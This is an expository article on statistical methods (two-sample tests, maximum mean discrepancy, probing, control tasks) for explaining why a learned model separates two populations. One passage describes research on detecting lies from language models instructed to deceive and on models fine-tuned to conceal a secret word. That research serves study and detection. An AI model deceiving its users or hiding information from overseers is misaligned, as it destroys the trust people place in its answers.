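# Explaining why a learned model separates two populations: from detecting a difference to identifying its causes

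## What it means for a model to separate two populations

A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from hand-written rules. Such models can sort people, texts or images into groups that human experts cannot tell apart. For example, a neural network trained on about 1.8 million retinal photographs ranks a pair of retinas, one from a woman and one from a man, correctly about 97 times in 100, while ophthalmologists do no better than chance, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025). Nobody can fully say which features the network uses. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) describes them as elusive even after heat maps and quantitative analysis.

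Other networks recognise a patient's race from X-rays, as Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. In both the retinal and X-ray cases, the difference is easy to demonstrate but hard to explain, partly because "explain" can mean several things. We need a few terms to distinguish those meanings.

### Embeddings, groups and features

A neural network's first layer turns an item into a list of numbers, each middle layer turns the previous list into a new one, and the last layer gives the output. The intermediate numbers are the network's *activations*, and a list of them can serve as the item's *embedding*, the vector that represents it in the model. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues used a language model to represent each of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple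 English Wikipedia as 768 numbers. The individual numbers may not mean anything to a reader, but paragraphs on the same subject tend to get similar lists, so those on mathematics gather in one region and those on video games in another.

A *group* is one of the two populations being compared, such as men or women, or patients with or without a disease. *Separation* means that the two groups' embeddings follow different distributions, as measured on items not used to find the difference. Separation can change, as it does between two cohorts of patients in *Clin-JEPA* (2026), a model of hospital records. Assigning each hospital stay to the cohort with the nearer average embedding is correct 52 to 56% of the time at admission and 83% of the time by hour 71. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

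A plot that appears to separate two populations is a good reason to measure the separation, but it can mislead. *Explainable AI for Infection Prevention and Control* (2025) plots hospital episodes in two dimensions, and the carriers of a drug-resistant bacterium cluster on one side, although carriage was not among the training labels. The plot was made with t-SNE, which can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, as de Bodt and colleagues point out. Two-dimensional plots also leave a lot out. For example, the two straight axes that best capture the variation among the Wikipedia paragraphs account for only 6.6% of it.

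A *feature* is a property of items that can differ between the groups. Some features come from direct measurement, some from a person who notices and names them, and some from a procedure that learns them from the embeddings. Learned features are at first unnamed directions in the embedding space. For the retina, Yamashita and colleagues measured 42 features by hand and by macro. Women had more oval optic discs, vessels closer to the centre of vision and a greener tint around the disc. A simple regression on these measurements alone identified the sex of people over 40 with 80.4% accuracy, so the measured features partly explain how a model can tell the sexes apart.

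### Classifiers, held-out data and AUC

A *classifier* is a rule that assigns an item to one of the groups, usually by giving it a score and applying a cut-off. The rule is learned from *training data*. But with hundreds of numbers per item, some combination of them will nearly always divide the training items by chance, so the classifier must be tested on *held-out data*, which played no part in the training.

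Keeping the training and test data separate takes some care. Balal, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the capability of deep learning models to predict age*, had 557,468 scans of the front of the eye from only 20,542 patients, about 27 scans each. If they had split the scans at random, a classifier could have done well by recognising patients whose other scans were in the training data. They therefore split the data by patient and kept 15% for the final evaluation. Many researchers also hold back a validation set for choosing settings. Delavari and colleagues, for example, divided 2,967 photographs into 2,071 for training, 448 for validation and 448 for testing.

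Held-out items from the same source as the training data share that source's peculiarities. The classifier in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) was 86.5% accurate on photographs from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 78.6% accurate on 252 photographs from an eye hospital. Diseased eyes account for much of the drop, since accuracy on the hospital's healthy eyes was 85.4%. Tests within the Biobank could not have shown how accurate the classifier would be on a different mix of patients.

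The usual measure of success is the *AUC*, the chance that the score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a classifier gives three women's photographs the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three men's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The woman scores higher in eight of the nine possible woman-man pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. With a cut-off of 0.5, however, the classifier mislabels the woman at 0.4 and the man at 0.6, so its accuracy is only 4/6, or 0.67.

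AUC and accuracy are easily confused. The 0.97 for retinal photographs is an AUC, although people often quote it as "97% accuracy". The classifier that Korot and colleagues built had an AUC of 0.93 but an accuracy of 86.5%, so the gap between the network and the 42 named measurements is probably narrower than the difference between 97 and 80.4.

### Five questions in one

Somebody who asks why a model separates two groups may want to know any of the following:

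1. Do the groups differ at all?
2. Can the difference be read off, so that one can tell an item's group from its embedding?
3. Which features make up the difference?
4. Which of those features does the model's output depend on?
5. Which of them explain how the groups came to differ in the world?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. For example, a measurement might follow the same bell curve in both groups, except that one curve sits a tenth of a standard deviation higher. With 10,000 people in each group, the difference between the averages is about seven times its standard error, so it is real beyond reasonable doubt. Yet the AUC is only 0.53, and the measurement is nearly useless for telling which group any one person belongs to.

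A model's ability to predict the group doesn't show which features it uses. A classifier that identifies a retinal photograph as a woman's could be using the shape of the optic disc, the course of the vessels, the tint, something nobody has thought to measure, or a mixture, and its AUC might be the same in every case.

Researchers most often go wrong when they infer that a model uses a feature because the feature is present. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with refusal. If the activations at some layer of a language model predict whether it will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer. But the layer may not compute refusal, because a concept from an earlier layer could be driving both the activations and the refusal. To find out, one has to change the activations and see whether refusals change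 with them. The paper's argument draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, in which evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one. From lowest to highest, the rungs are: association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and the counterfactual (would changing A have changed B in this instance?).

This confusion is common. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the insides of models and judged that about half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the evidence supported. This was a pilot study, and the result depends heavily on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes". They attribute the problem to the field's still-developing vocabulary rather than to bad experiments. Similarly, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the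 internal mechanisms of neural networks, that work from 2016 to 2019 produced a rich catalogue of the information present in activations, but that what one can conclude from its presence alone still needs careful thought.

### Cause in the model and cause in the world

The last two questions in the list are both about causes, and the same definition of a cause applies to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a view on which C is a cause of E if changing C, in a way that can affect E only through C, would change E. Barometer readings are correlated with storms because air pressure affects both, but moving the needle by hand will not bring on a storm. The two questions differ in where one makes the change.

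A feature is a *cause in the model* if changing it and nothing else, in the input or in the activations, changes the model's output. Let f be the model, and let x and x′ be two versions of an item that differ only in the feature. The feature is a cause in the model for the items under study if f(x) and f(x′) differ for at least some of them. This definition does not depend on how the items were produced.

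A feature is a *cause in the world* if it is part of the process that made the groups differ, whether or not any model uses it. For a disease, that process includes what made people ill, such as smoking, and what the illness then did to them, such as a shadow on the lung. This uses the word "cause" slightly loosely, because the shadow helps explain why images of sick people differ from images of healthy people but did not cause the disease. A feature that accompanies the disease only because of how the data were collected is not part of the process.

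Either kind of cause can occur without the other, as in the following hypothetical example. A hospital X-rays 500 patients who have a lung disease and 500 who do not. Most of the sick patients are on a ward whose scanner prints a small letter in the corner of each image, so the letter appears on 450 of the 500 images of sick patients and on 50 of the 500 others. The disease also slightly thickens the lining of the lung. A model trained on such images learns to use only the letter and reaches an AUC of 0.90.

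Painting out the letter lowers the model's score, and painting it onto a healthy patient's image raises it. The letter is therefore a cause of the score but not of the disease, since a different scanner would have left every patient exactly as sick or as well. The disease produced the thickening, so the thickening is part of how the groups came to differ, but retouching it out of every image would not change the score. A second classifier might even detect the thickening from the model's embeddings, although it has no effect on the model's output. Held-out images from the same hospital do not reveal any of this, because they carry the letter in the same proportions. At a second hospital, where the scanner prints the letter on every image, the model's AUC is 0.5.

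Shortcuts like the letter also occur in real hospital data. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a toolkit for finding them in medical images, cites a case in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip fractures perfectly, and another in which models took a chest drain as the sign of a collapsed lung. The drain is harder to classify because doctors insert it to treat the collapse, so it is part of the process that made the images differ. But a model that depends on it will miss untreated patients.

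Which kind of cause to look for depends on what the explanation is for. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a bank with a biology laboratory. An applicant refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model responds to, however arbitrary that may be. A biologist who models how leukaemia cells respond to drugs cares about the genes and hardly at all about the particular model, since many others would have fitted the data just as well. But an explanation that is true to the data in this sense still follows correlations, which are not enough to identify a cause in the world. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between auditing a model and learning about the phenomenon behind it, and says the two goals "must not be conflated". It adds that what a scientist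 learns through a model remains an association unless further assumptions are made.

### Which populations

Much of the evidence comes from medical studies in which models compare men with women, sick people with healthy people, or, using a blood test, people with and without Alzheimer's disease. Researchers did not assign people to these groups, so the groups may differ in many ways besides the one of interest. Delavari and colleagues tried to limit these other differences by matching their male and female patients for age, ethnicity, disease severity and blood sugar control.

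Other work compares whole datasets of text or images. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for properties that are more common in one dataset's documents than in another's. For example, it compares film descriptions from different genres, and two language models' answers to the same prompts.

Honest and deceptive answers from a language model are a third case, and much depends on how one defines a deceptive answer. A false answer from a model that does not know the truth is a mistake. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) therefore counts a reply as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. *Did you lie?* (2026) similarly keeps only questions to which the model demonstrably knows the answer. Because the instruction to deceive accompanies the lies, a classifier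 could detect the instruction instead of the lies themselves, as with the scanner's letter. The classifier in the audit study therefore receives the question and the reply but not the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions given to the model before the conversation.

Finally, the two groups can be the activations of one model before and after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, call this comparison "model diffing". They feed the same text to both versions and subtract one embedding from the other at the same position, so every item has an exact partner and the text cannot account for the difference. Some of their models were fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The real-world cause of the difference is then the training,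 and because the experimenters know the word, they can check a proposed explanation against it, which is seldom possible in a study of patients.

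## Detecting a difference between two groups of embeddings

The first of the five questions is whether the two groups differ at all, which statisticians call the *two-sample problem*. Let P and Q be the distributions of the two groups' embeddings, so that separation means P and Q are different. We can observe only a sample from each, and even two samples from the same distribution will differ a little by chance.

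A *two-sample test* therefore reduces the two samples to one number, the *test statistic*, which tends to grow as P and Q move apart. The *null hypothesis* is that P = Q. The *p-value* is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if P = Q. Researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance. A threshold of 0.05 gives a false alarm in 5% of the cases where there is no difference. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference, and it depends on the statistic because each statistic responds to only some kinds of difference.

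### The distance between the means

An obvious statistic is the distance between the two groups' average embeddings. Kirchler, Khorasani and colleagues (2019), in *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning*, applied this idea to the hidden layers of neural networks. On audio samples, photographs and three-dimensional brain scans, their tests missed fewer real differences than the leading alternatives, by up to 35 percentage points. Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging*, use this version:

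S = nm/(n + m) × ‖μX − μY‖²

Here n and m are the group sizes, μX and μY are the groups' average embeddings, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first factor grows with the group sizes because averages of larger samples vary less by chance, so the same distance between them is stronger evidence of a difference.

The p-value comes from a *permutation test*, which shuffles the group labels at random many times and recalculates S each time, using the same embeddings. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles in which S is at least as large as with the true labels. This works because items are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, as *A Unified Data Representation Learning for Non-parametric Two-sample Testing* (2024) explains, so the true labels should not give an unusually large S.

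Suppose each embedding is a single number, and one group has the values 7, 8 and 9 while the other has 1, 2 and 3. There are 20 ways to split six values into two labelled groups of three. Only the actual split and the one with the groups swapped put the averages this far apart, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With three items per group, the p-value can't be lower than 0.1, however far apart the groups are.

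Comparing averages misses any difference between the groups that doesn't affect their averages. For instance, S will usually be small if the groups have the same centre but one is more spread out.

### Held-out accuracy as a test

A classifier can detect many other kinds of difference. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) take two equal-sized groups and label the items in one group 0 and those in the other 1. They shuffle the items, split them into a training set and a test set, train a classifier on the training set and record its accuracy on the test set. If P = Q, each prediction has a 1/2 chance of being correct. The accuracy on N test items then has a mean of 1/2 and a standard error of 1/(2√N), from which one can calculate a p-value.

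Suppose a classifier labels 240 of 400 held-out embeddings correctly, an accuracy of 0.60. The standard error is 1/(2√400), or 0.025, so the accuracy is four standard errors above chance. The p-value is about 0.00003, so the groups almost certainly differ.

The two groups may not differ by much, though. Suppose the classifier's scores are normally distributed in each group, with the same standard deviation, and the two means are d standard deviations apart. The best cut-off, halfway between the means, classifies a proportion Φ(d/2) of each group correctly, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below a point z standard deviations above the mean. An accuracy of 0.60 therefore means that d is only about 0.5. The two curves then share 80% of their area, and the AUC is 0.64. The estimate of d is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for the accuracy runs from 0.55 to 0.65, which corresponds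 to values of d between about 0.26 and 0.76.

The same calculation for other numbers of items shows how little the p-value reveals about the size of a difference:

| Held-out items | Accuracy | Standard errors above chance | Standard deviations between centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.60 | 1.3 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 4.0 | 1.05 |
| 400 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.51 |
| 40,000 | 0.51 | 4.0 | 0.05 |

The last three rows have the same p-value, but the distance between the centres is about 20 times greater in the row for 100 items than in the row for 40,000. The accuracy or the AUC, rather than the p-value, shows the size of the difference.

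A disappointing accuracy doesn't prove that the groups are the same, since a better classifier might separate them, or the test set might be too small. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the power:

power ≈ Φ((ε√N − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²))

Here ε is the classifier's true accuracy minus 1/2, and z is 1.64 for a threshold of 0.05. A classifier with a true accuracy of 0.60 has a 64% chance of detecting the difference with 100 held-out items and a 99% chance with 400. But holding out more items leaves fewer for training, and a flexible classifier needs many training items to reach a high accuracy.

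In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared samples from a normal distribution with samples from a distribution that had a different shape but the same mean and variance. A classical test that compares average ranks did worst, as expected. A small neural network did almost as well as the best specialised one-dimensional test.

Accuracy also discards information, because a prediction that barely crosses the cut-off counts as much as a confident one. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) recommends using continuous scores because they give the test more power. One can also rank the test items by score and apply the Mann-Whitney test, whose statistic is a rescaled AUC.

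### Maximum mean discrepancy

The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, can detect differences of any shape without training a classifier. It requires a *kernel*, which is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two embeddings are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

This equals 1 when the two embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ controls how quickly it falls. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show that the squared MMD is

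MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are random members of one group, y and y′ are random members of the other, and E stands for an average. In words, one adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity across the groups. If P = Q, all three averages are equal and the result is 0. With a Gaussian kernel the converse also holds, so the MMD is 0 only if P = Q. Not every kernel has this property. If k(x, y) is simply the dot product of x and y, then MMD² is the squared distance between the means.

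MMD can be large even when two groups have the same mean. In this example, half the members of the first group have the value −2 and half have the value 2, while every member of the second has the value 0, so both means are 0. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.50 within the first group, 1 within the second and 0.135 across the two, so MMD² is 0.50 + 1 − 2 × 0.135 = 1.23. With real samples, one averages over the available pairs of items and finds the p-value by shuffling the group labels.

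The MMD also comes with a *witness function*, which indicates where the groups differ:

f(t) = E[k(x, t)] − E[k(y, t)]

The witness function f compares how similar a point t is, on average, to the members of each group. In the example, f(2) is 0.365 because the first group is more common around 2, and f(0) is −0.865 because the second group is more common around 0. The average of f over the first group minus its average over the second is 1.23, which equals MMD². Gretton and colleagues illustrate this with a normal and a Laplace distribution that have the same mean and variance. The witness function is negative where the Laplace distribution is denser, at its sharper central peak and in its heavier tails, and positive in between.

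*AutoML Two-Sample Test* points out that using a classifier's accuracy as the statistic also amounts to comparing a function's average over one group with its average over the other, where the classifier is the witness function. The MMD's witness function comes from a formula, whereas a classifier has to be learned. Learning takes data but can produce a function better suited to the two groups.

### False and inflated separation

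With hundreds of numbers per item, a classifier can nearly always separate its training items, even if they were assigned to groups at random. Suppose 100 embeddings of 768 numbers each are split into two groups by coin toss. A linear classifier has a weight for each coordinate and a constant, so it has 769 adjustable numbers. Requiring a score of exactly 1 for every member of one group and −1 for every member of the other imposes only 100 equations. With more unknowns than equations, a solution exists unless the points happen to line up in some special way, so the classifier can separate the two groups perfectly however the coins landed.

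Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *So you think you can PLS-DA?*, demonstrated this with random points and random labels. They used partial least-squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA), which projects data onto the directions that best match the labels. Once there were at least twice as many features as samples, the method separated the two groups perfectly, but its error rate on held-out data in cross-validation stayed between 0.48 and 0.53. Many genetic datasets have a much higher ratio of features to samples, with perhaps 50 samples and 50,000 genes. *Can We Trust Score Plots?* describes the same effect in simulated data, where the fitted items appear perfectly separated when plotted, but the cross-validated and test items overlap heavily.

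Held-out data solve this problem, as does repeating the whole procedure, including training, for every shuffle of the labels. Neither helps if the items are not independent of one another. The standard error of 0.025 in the example above assumes 400 independent results. Suppose the 400 texts come from 20 authors, each with 20 texts and each in only one group. If the classifier gets one of an author's texts right, it will probably get the others right too. With a correlation of 0.5 between results for texts by the same author, the variance of the accuracy is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 times larger. The 400 texts then give only as precise an estimate as about 38 independent ones, and an accuracy of 0.60 is only 1.2 standard errors above chance. Splitting the data by author, as Balal and colleagues split theirs by patient, still leaves only 20 authors. A permutation test should therefore shuffle the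 labels of whole authors, not of single texts.

Two groups can also differ only in how their items depend on each other. Dorigo (2026), in *Localizing Global Discrepancies*, constructs two groups whose members are indistinguishable one at a time, so any classifier given a single item has an AUC of 0.5. But the members of one group share a hidden parameter, which becomes visible when many of them are examined together. Tests that treat the items as independent are not designed to find such a difference.

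Two-dimensional plots are another source of error. As the previous section mentioned, t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, and Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that there is no limit to the exaggeration. t-SNE converts distances into probabilities of being neighbours. The probability that point i has point j as its neighbour is exp(−Dij/2σ²), where Dij is the squared distance between them, divided by the sum of the same expression over all of i's possible neighbours. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(−C/2σ²), which cancels, so the plot stays the same.

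For example, suppose that each point in two clusters is a distance of 1 from members of its own cluster and 3 from members of the other. The *silhouette score*, the gap between these two distances divided by the larger one, is 0.67. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to 31.64 and 31.76 and lowers the silhouette score to 0.004, but t-SNE produces the same two clusters. Bergam and colleagues also started with 200 points at equal distances from one another, which have no clusters, and obtained very different plots by changing the squared distances by about 1%. For a real dataset of 2,638 single cells, they built an "impostor" with much weaker clusters but an almost indistinguishable plot.

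Plots can also hide structure. Adding a single point midway between two high-dimensional clusters destroyed the clusters in Bergam and colleagues' plot. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) plots 1,000 points that lie on two opposite caps of a 20-dimensional sphere. t-SNE correctly shows two clusters but loses the arrangement of the points inside each. De Bodt and colleagues advise against further analysis of two-dimensional coordinates and recommend an independent test of whatever a plot suggests. An independent test is especially important when the plot suggested the groups, because two clusters chosen for being far apart will pass a test on the same items.

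### Where and in what the groups differ

Once a test has detected a difference, the witness function is one way to identify which items are responsible for it. Dorigo shows that, when one of the two distributions is known, an item's expected contribution to the MMD is proportional to the witness function at that item. The items that contribute most need not be outliers. If one group has two hundred ordinary recipes and the other has fifty, the recipes may account for most of the difference, while a single very strange text among a thousand hardly affects it.

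Javanbakhat and colleagues score each item's contribution more directly, by removing the item and recording how much S falls. They tried this on a group of 200 images of squares and a second group of 40 squares and 160 ellipses. As expected, the typical ellipse had a positive score and the typical square in the second group had a negative one. Removing the highest-scoring images raised the p-value. The scores identify the images that matter, but a person still has to look at them and notice that they are ellipses. LatentDiff, described in the section on sparse autoencoders, ranks items by how much denser one group is around them than the other, and a person also has to interpret the ranking.

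In *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power*, Jitkrittum, Szabó and colleagues (2016) reveal the difference at a *test location*, a point in the space chosen so that the difference there is large relative to its variability. The maximum of the witness function is not ideal because the difference there may be large but also vary a lot from sample to sample. They search for the location using half the data and run the test on the other half, which keeps the p-value valid.

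In one experiment, they represented papers from the machine-learning conference NIPS by the weighted frequencies of 2,000 words and compared papers on Bayesian inference with papers on neuroscience. At a threshold of 0.01, the test detected the difference in all 500 trials with an optimised location, but in only 30% with a random one. When they split the Bayesian papers at random, leaving no real difference to find, the optimised test gave a false alarm in 1.2% of trials. A test location is a list of 2,000 word weights, so one can see which words have the largest. The words that most often ranked near the top were "spike", "markov" and "cortex", followed by "dropout", "recurr", "iii" and "gibb" (words are cut to their stems).

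These words make sense, but Jitkrittum and colleagues had assigned papers to the two groups by searching their titles for keywords, including "markov", "spike" and "cortex". The experiment is therefore more useful as a check that the method recovers a known difference than as a discovery about the two fields. They also compared photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, using 1,632 pixels as variables. The optimised locations put the most weight around the nose, the upper lip and the smile lines. The photographs showed only 70 actors, so it is uncertain how well the result would apply to other people.

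Neither experiment defines what it means for a variable to be part of the difference, but *Variable Selection in Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Interpretable Distribution Comparison* (Mitsuzawa, Kanagawa and colleagues, 2023) does. It starts with the largest set of variables that have the same joint distribution in both groups and are independent of all the other variables within each group. These variables are redundant, and the rest form the *discriminating set*. Mitsuzawa and colleagues prove that every pair of distributions has exactly one discriminating set, which is empty only if the two distributions are identical.

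If only variable 1's distribution differs between the groups and the two variables are independent, the discriminating set contains only variable 1. Now suppose each variable follows the same bell curve in both groups, but the two are independent in one group and always equal in the other. Neither variable can distinguish the groups on its own, so the set contains both. The definition also includes variables that one might prefer to leave out. If variable 2 has the same distribution in both groups but is correlated with variable 1, whose distribution differs, the set still contains both.

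Mitsuzawa and colleagues estimate the set by giving each variable its own weight in the kernel and adjusting the weights to maximise the power of the MMD test, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. They tested this on artificial data with 200 items per group and 20 variables, two of which differed. When the two variables differed only in their correlation, their method found both, while a rival method that examines variables one at a time found neither, even though it was given the correct number to look for. Subtler differences required more data. When only the shape of the distributions differed, the better version of their method needed about 600 items to score 0.87 out of 1 for finding the right variables without adding wrong ones, and the simpler version needed about 1,200.

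Mitsuzawa and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated network of water pipes, comparing readings from 33 pressure sensors in the week before a leak began with readings from the same sensors in the week after. The method selected five sensors and gave the highest weight to one close to the leak. However, the 168 hourly readings in each week are not independent. The researchers also divided every reading by the sensor's first reading of that week, so an unusual first reading would shift all the others. Comparing two weeks without a new leak would show how many sensors the method selects anyway.

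Their traffic experiment avoids this problem by running a simulation 400 times with open roads and 400 times with two blocked lanes, each time with a new random seed. The 768 variables are vehicle counts from 64 sensors in 12 five-minute intervals, and the method selected 22 of them. At the highest-ranked sensor and time, traffic flowed in the open network but had stopped in the blocked one, so an engineer knows where and when to look for the obstruction.

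The Wikipedia embeddings in the previous section also consist of 768 numbers, but we would learn almost nothing about the paragraphs from a list of 22 selected coordinates, because no coordinate has a meaning like "cars at this junction after ten minutes". The selection would also depend on the choice of axes. Suppose two groups of embeddings have independent coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, and differ only by a shift of 1 in the first coordinate. That coordinate alone gives an AUC of 0.76, and the discriminating set contains only that coordinate. If we rotate the space so that the shift is spread evenly over all 768 coordinates, each one shifts by just 0.036 and has an AUC of 0.51, and the discriminating set contains all of them. The rotation doesn't change the distances between embeddings, the MMD with a Gaussian kernel, or the AUC of the best linear classifier.

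If a network's next layer begins by multiplying the embedding by a weight matrix, adjusting that matrix could cancel such a rotation and leave the network's output unchanged. Training therefore does not strongly push the coordinates to line up with properties that people would recognise. A test location in such a space is also just a list of 768 numbers, although one can look up the items closest to it and try to work out what they have in common.

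## Probing: what can be read from an embedding

In probing, a researcher first picks a property, such as a patient's age or whether an answer is a lie, and then checks whether it can be read from the embeddings. A two-sample test, by contrast, can show that two groups of embeddings differ without anyone naming a property that differs.

A property is *decodable* from a model's embeddings if a classifier trained on labelled embeddings predicts the property for held-out items better than chance. Researchers call this classifier a *probe*. Decodability differs from separation, which concerns only group membership. A model also does not necessarily use a property that is decodable from its embeddings, as the refusal example in the first section showed. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, note that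 it is unclear how to establish whether a network that detects disease uses the information about race or sex that it may encode.

*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) compares three versions of a brain-scan network, two trained and one with random weights. It reports that a probe can identify the site a scan came from even in the untrained version. Random weights scramble a scan but can preserve much of its information, so a probe may find properties that the network never learned to represent.

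### How a linear probe works

Most probes are linear. They multiply each number in the embedding h by a weight and add up the results:

s = w · h + b

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant and s is the score. The usual training method is logistic regression, which converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). It adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. The model that produced the embeddings stays fixed. The AUC on held-out items measures how well the probe works.

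A *mean-difference probe* needs no fitting. Its weights are the average embedding of items with the property minus the average embedding of items without it. The probe is convenient when there are few examples, but it does not account for how noisy each coordinate is. Suppose a property raises each of two independent coordinates by 1, and their standard deviations are 0.5 and 2. The mean-difference probe weights them equally and has an AUC of 0.75. Dividing each weight by the coordinate's variance, as linear discriminant analysis does in this case, raises the AUC to 0.93. Even the better probe's weights do not describe how the groups differ, for reasons given in the section on feature attribution.

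A probe's score means little unless it is compared with a simple guess and with a network trained for the same task. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* reports probes that predict a patient's age from the last layers of three networks trained to find abnormalities in chest X-rays, with an average error of 11.3 to 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for everybody gives an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained end to end to predict age has an error of 6.4 years. The probes therefore achieved only a quarter to a third of that network's improvement over guessing, although their result was highly significant in a permutation test (p < 0.0001).

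### Does the probe read the property or learn it?

A neural network can also serve as a probe and can detect properties that no linear probe can. But a flexible probe might compute the property from other information in the embedding rather than read it directly. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if an embedding preserves all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

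They propose a check called a *control task*. Their probes read parts of speech, divided into 45 tags, from the embeddings of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

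| Probe | Embeddings | Part of speech, % | Random tags, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The linear probe and the larger neural network are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can also memorise nearly all the random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's second layer are less accurate than probes on its first and barely more accurate than probes on an untrained network, but they are also worse at memorising random tags, which suggests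 that they depend less on recognising individual words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that embeddings cannot contain the answers to a random task, after its own probe got 74% of the random tags right. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to somebody who already has the embeddings. This number is higher for a probe that needs a lot of training data or many parameters, so the measure penalises memorisation.

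One can also design a control for a particular nuisance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover a correct answer when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control probes are therefore trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat them by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for another, so position cannot be the whole explanation. The same method would work for retinal photographs from several cameras. One would shuffle the sex labels within each camera and measure how much better the real probe does than the control.

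### From a readable property to a group difference

To explain a difference between groups by probing, one trains a probe for each candidate property and applies it to held-out members of both groups. Even if a probe can decode a property, that property can be part of the difference only if it is more common or stronger in one group than in the other.

For example, suppose we want to know how two newspapers' articles differ. A probe for whether an article quotes a politician is correct 90% of the time, both for articles that do and for articles that don't. It flags 58% of one paper's articles and 26% of the other's. If the true share of articles that quote a politician is p, the probe flags 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p, so the true shares are 60% and 20%. A probe for the past tense might be correct 99% of the time but flag 70% of the articles in both papers. Tense is easier to read from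 the embeddings than quotation, but it isn't part of the difference between the papers.

This calculation assumes that the probe makes the same errors in both groups. It may not, especially if it was trained on only one of them.

Probing also finds only properties that somebody has thought to label. Probes for all 42 retinal features that Yamashita and colleagues measured could show which are decodable and which differ between the sexes. They would miss any other feature, even if it accounted for most of the separation. As with a two-sample test, failing to find a property doesn't prove that it is absent.

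### Aliasing

Even a successful probe may not have learned the property it is named after. Two properties are *aliased* if they have identical labels throughout the training data. Training uses only the embeddings and the labels, so it produces the same probe for either property. That probe is also equally accurate for both properties on held-out items where their labels match, so we can't tell from this accuracy, however high, which property the probe learned.

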